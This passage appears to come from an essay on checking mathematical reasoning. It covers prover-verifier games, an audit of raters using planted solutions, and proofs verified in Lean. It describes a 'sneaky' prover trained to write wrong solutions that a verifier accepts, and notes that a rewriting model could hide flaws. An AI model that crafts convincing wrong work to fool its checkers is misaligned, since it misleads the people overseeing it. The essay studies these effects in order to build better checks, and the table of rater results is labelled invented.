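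To address this, they trained two models in a repeated game. A small "verifier" learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger "prover" wrote solutions in one of two roles. It was rewarded for solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct, provided they were actually correct in the helpful role or incorrect in the sneaky role. The verifier then trained on the new solutions, and the game repeated. Over several rounds, people with 45 seconds per solution got faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work.

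By the end of the game's first round, a tiny classifier could tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones almost perfectly. Since most helpful solutions were right and most sneaky ones wrong, the verifier could have learned to judge solutions by their style instead of checking the mathematics. In the last round, the classifier did no better than chance.

The checkable solutions were about 60% accurate, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing its answer. With small models, accuracy was 57.0% before rewriting and 56.9% after, compared with 22.3% for their version of the older method. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.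 The second model could also change the steps while keeping the final answer, which could hide a flaw in the original reasoning.

### An audit with planted solutions

An organizer can measure how much presentation sways a particular group of raters by planting solutions whose correctness is known. Each problem needs a correct and an incorrect solution, both written in a plain and a polished version.

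*LEMMA* (2025) produces incorrect solutions by having a language model insert a plausible mistake into a correct solution and carry it through to a wrong answer without correcting or mentioning it. Real mistakes are probably better test material. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) starts from students' wrong solutions and has a model correct them while keeping their structure and style, which produces a well-matched pair. Software can then add headers, bold text and typeset equations to both solutions, and a person should confirm that each mistake is still there.

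Each rater should see only one of the four versions of a problem, chosen at random, because a correct version would reveal the mistake in an incorrect one. Planted solutions should look like the other solutions raters review. They should also be a small share of the total, since raters who notice that half the solutions are wrong may become more suspicious than usual.

Suppose 20 raters each judge 80 problems, 20 in each version. These are invented results for three of them:

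| Rater | Wrong plain accepted | Wrong polished accepted | Right plain accepted | Right polished accepted | d′ plain | d′ polished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| B | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| C | 5 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 1.06 | 1.42 |

Rater A accepts 30% of the plain wrong solutions and 50% of the polished ones. Polish does not affect Rater B's judgments. It raises Rater C's acceptance rate by 10 points for wrong solutions and 20 points for right ones, so C is better at telling them apart when they are polished.

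With so few solutions, none of this is reliable for an individual. The margin of error on A's 20-point difference is about 30 points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in acceptance of wrong solutions, at the usual 5% threshold, the number needed in each format is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 353

The 20 raters together give 400 verdicts on wrong solutions in each format, which is enough to measure the group. Measuring one rater that precisely would take about 700 wrong solutions and 700 right ones, or nearly 18 hours of work at 45 seconds each. Kirchner and colleagues let nobody work for more than four hours, to limit fatigue and learning.

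The formula treats verdicts as independent, but some raters are more lenient than others and some mistakes are easier to spot. Kim and colleagues accounted for this with a regression that included a separate term for each participant and each question. An audit also needs many problems. If the effect of polish varied between problems with a standard deviation of 15 points, an audit with only five problems could be off by 13 points no matter how many raters took part. With 80 problems, that error would fall to about 3 points.

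Kirchner and colleagues' test of human raters is a useful template. They randomly assigned a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions to 75 people, gave no feedback, and collected 15,983 verdicts. They excluded four people who did no better than chance, but an organizer auditing a real team should keep such people in the analysis, because their verdicts are in the team's data too.

The audit can also help the organizer choose between review methods. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) proposes a rule for automated checkers that would work equally well for people. Under this rule, the organizer would set a limit on the share of valid solutions rejected and, among the methods that stay below that limit, pick the one that rejects the most invalid solutions.

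### Proofs that a computer checks

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the basic rules of logic. Nobody has to be persuaded that a step in such a proof is valid. Lean is a programming language for writing these proofs, and elegant layout and technical vocabulary do not affect whether its checker accepts them.

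On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. No rater could read that much. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

1. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library.
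2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent programs had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. With an additional axiom, the code could have assumed something it needed to prove.

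Computers can do everything on this list except judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Here, human experts had already settled that question. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before there was a proof.

Other statements need more care. The four criteria come from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post that gives a flawed two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The post's version uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any proof of it. A mistake can also make a theorem too easy to prove. If someone stated the theorem about odd squares for numbers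 that are both odd and even, Lean would accept a proof, because there are no such numbers.

Even Lean code can serve as presentation. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of those doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader who sees Lean code next to a paper might assume a computer has checked the main result. Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. For a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and the post's writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all.

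The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), says believing a theorem because Lean checked it is basically an appeal to authority. That is fair, but other people can test this authority by running their own checkers, and they can't test a confident tone or a neat table that way.

The resources needed to verify a proof vary enormously. Xena describes borrowing a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile a 13-million-line proof. For ordinary papers, Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results.

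Most reasoning has no such check. A computer can confirm that (30 + 60) / 2 = 45, but it can't reject 45 as the answer to the car problem until someone specifies what "average speed" means. A formal proof can't settle what words mean, which assumptions to accept or how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. Those questions make up much of the dispute in a legal analysis, a medical diagnosis, a moral argument or an explanation of an experiment.

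Software can partly check arguments that mix calculation with ordinary language. *VeryTrace* (2026) translates the steps of a model's reasoning into a checkable form. In a small test, it wrongly accepted reasoning 9.7% of the time and wrongly rejected it 11.4% of the time. Steps that don't fit its small set of inference patterns may need review by a language model, whose judgments may also depend on presentation.
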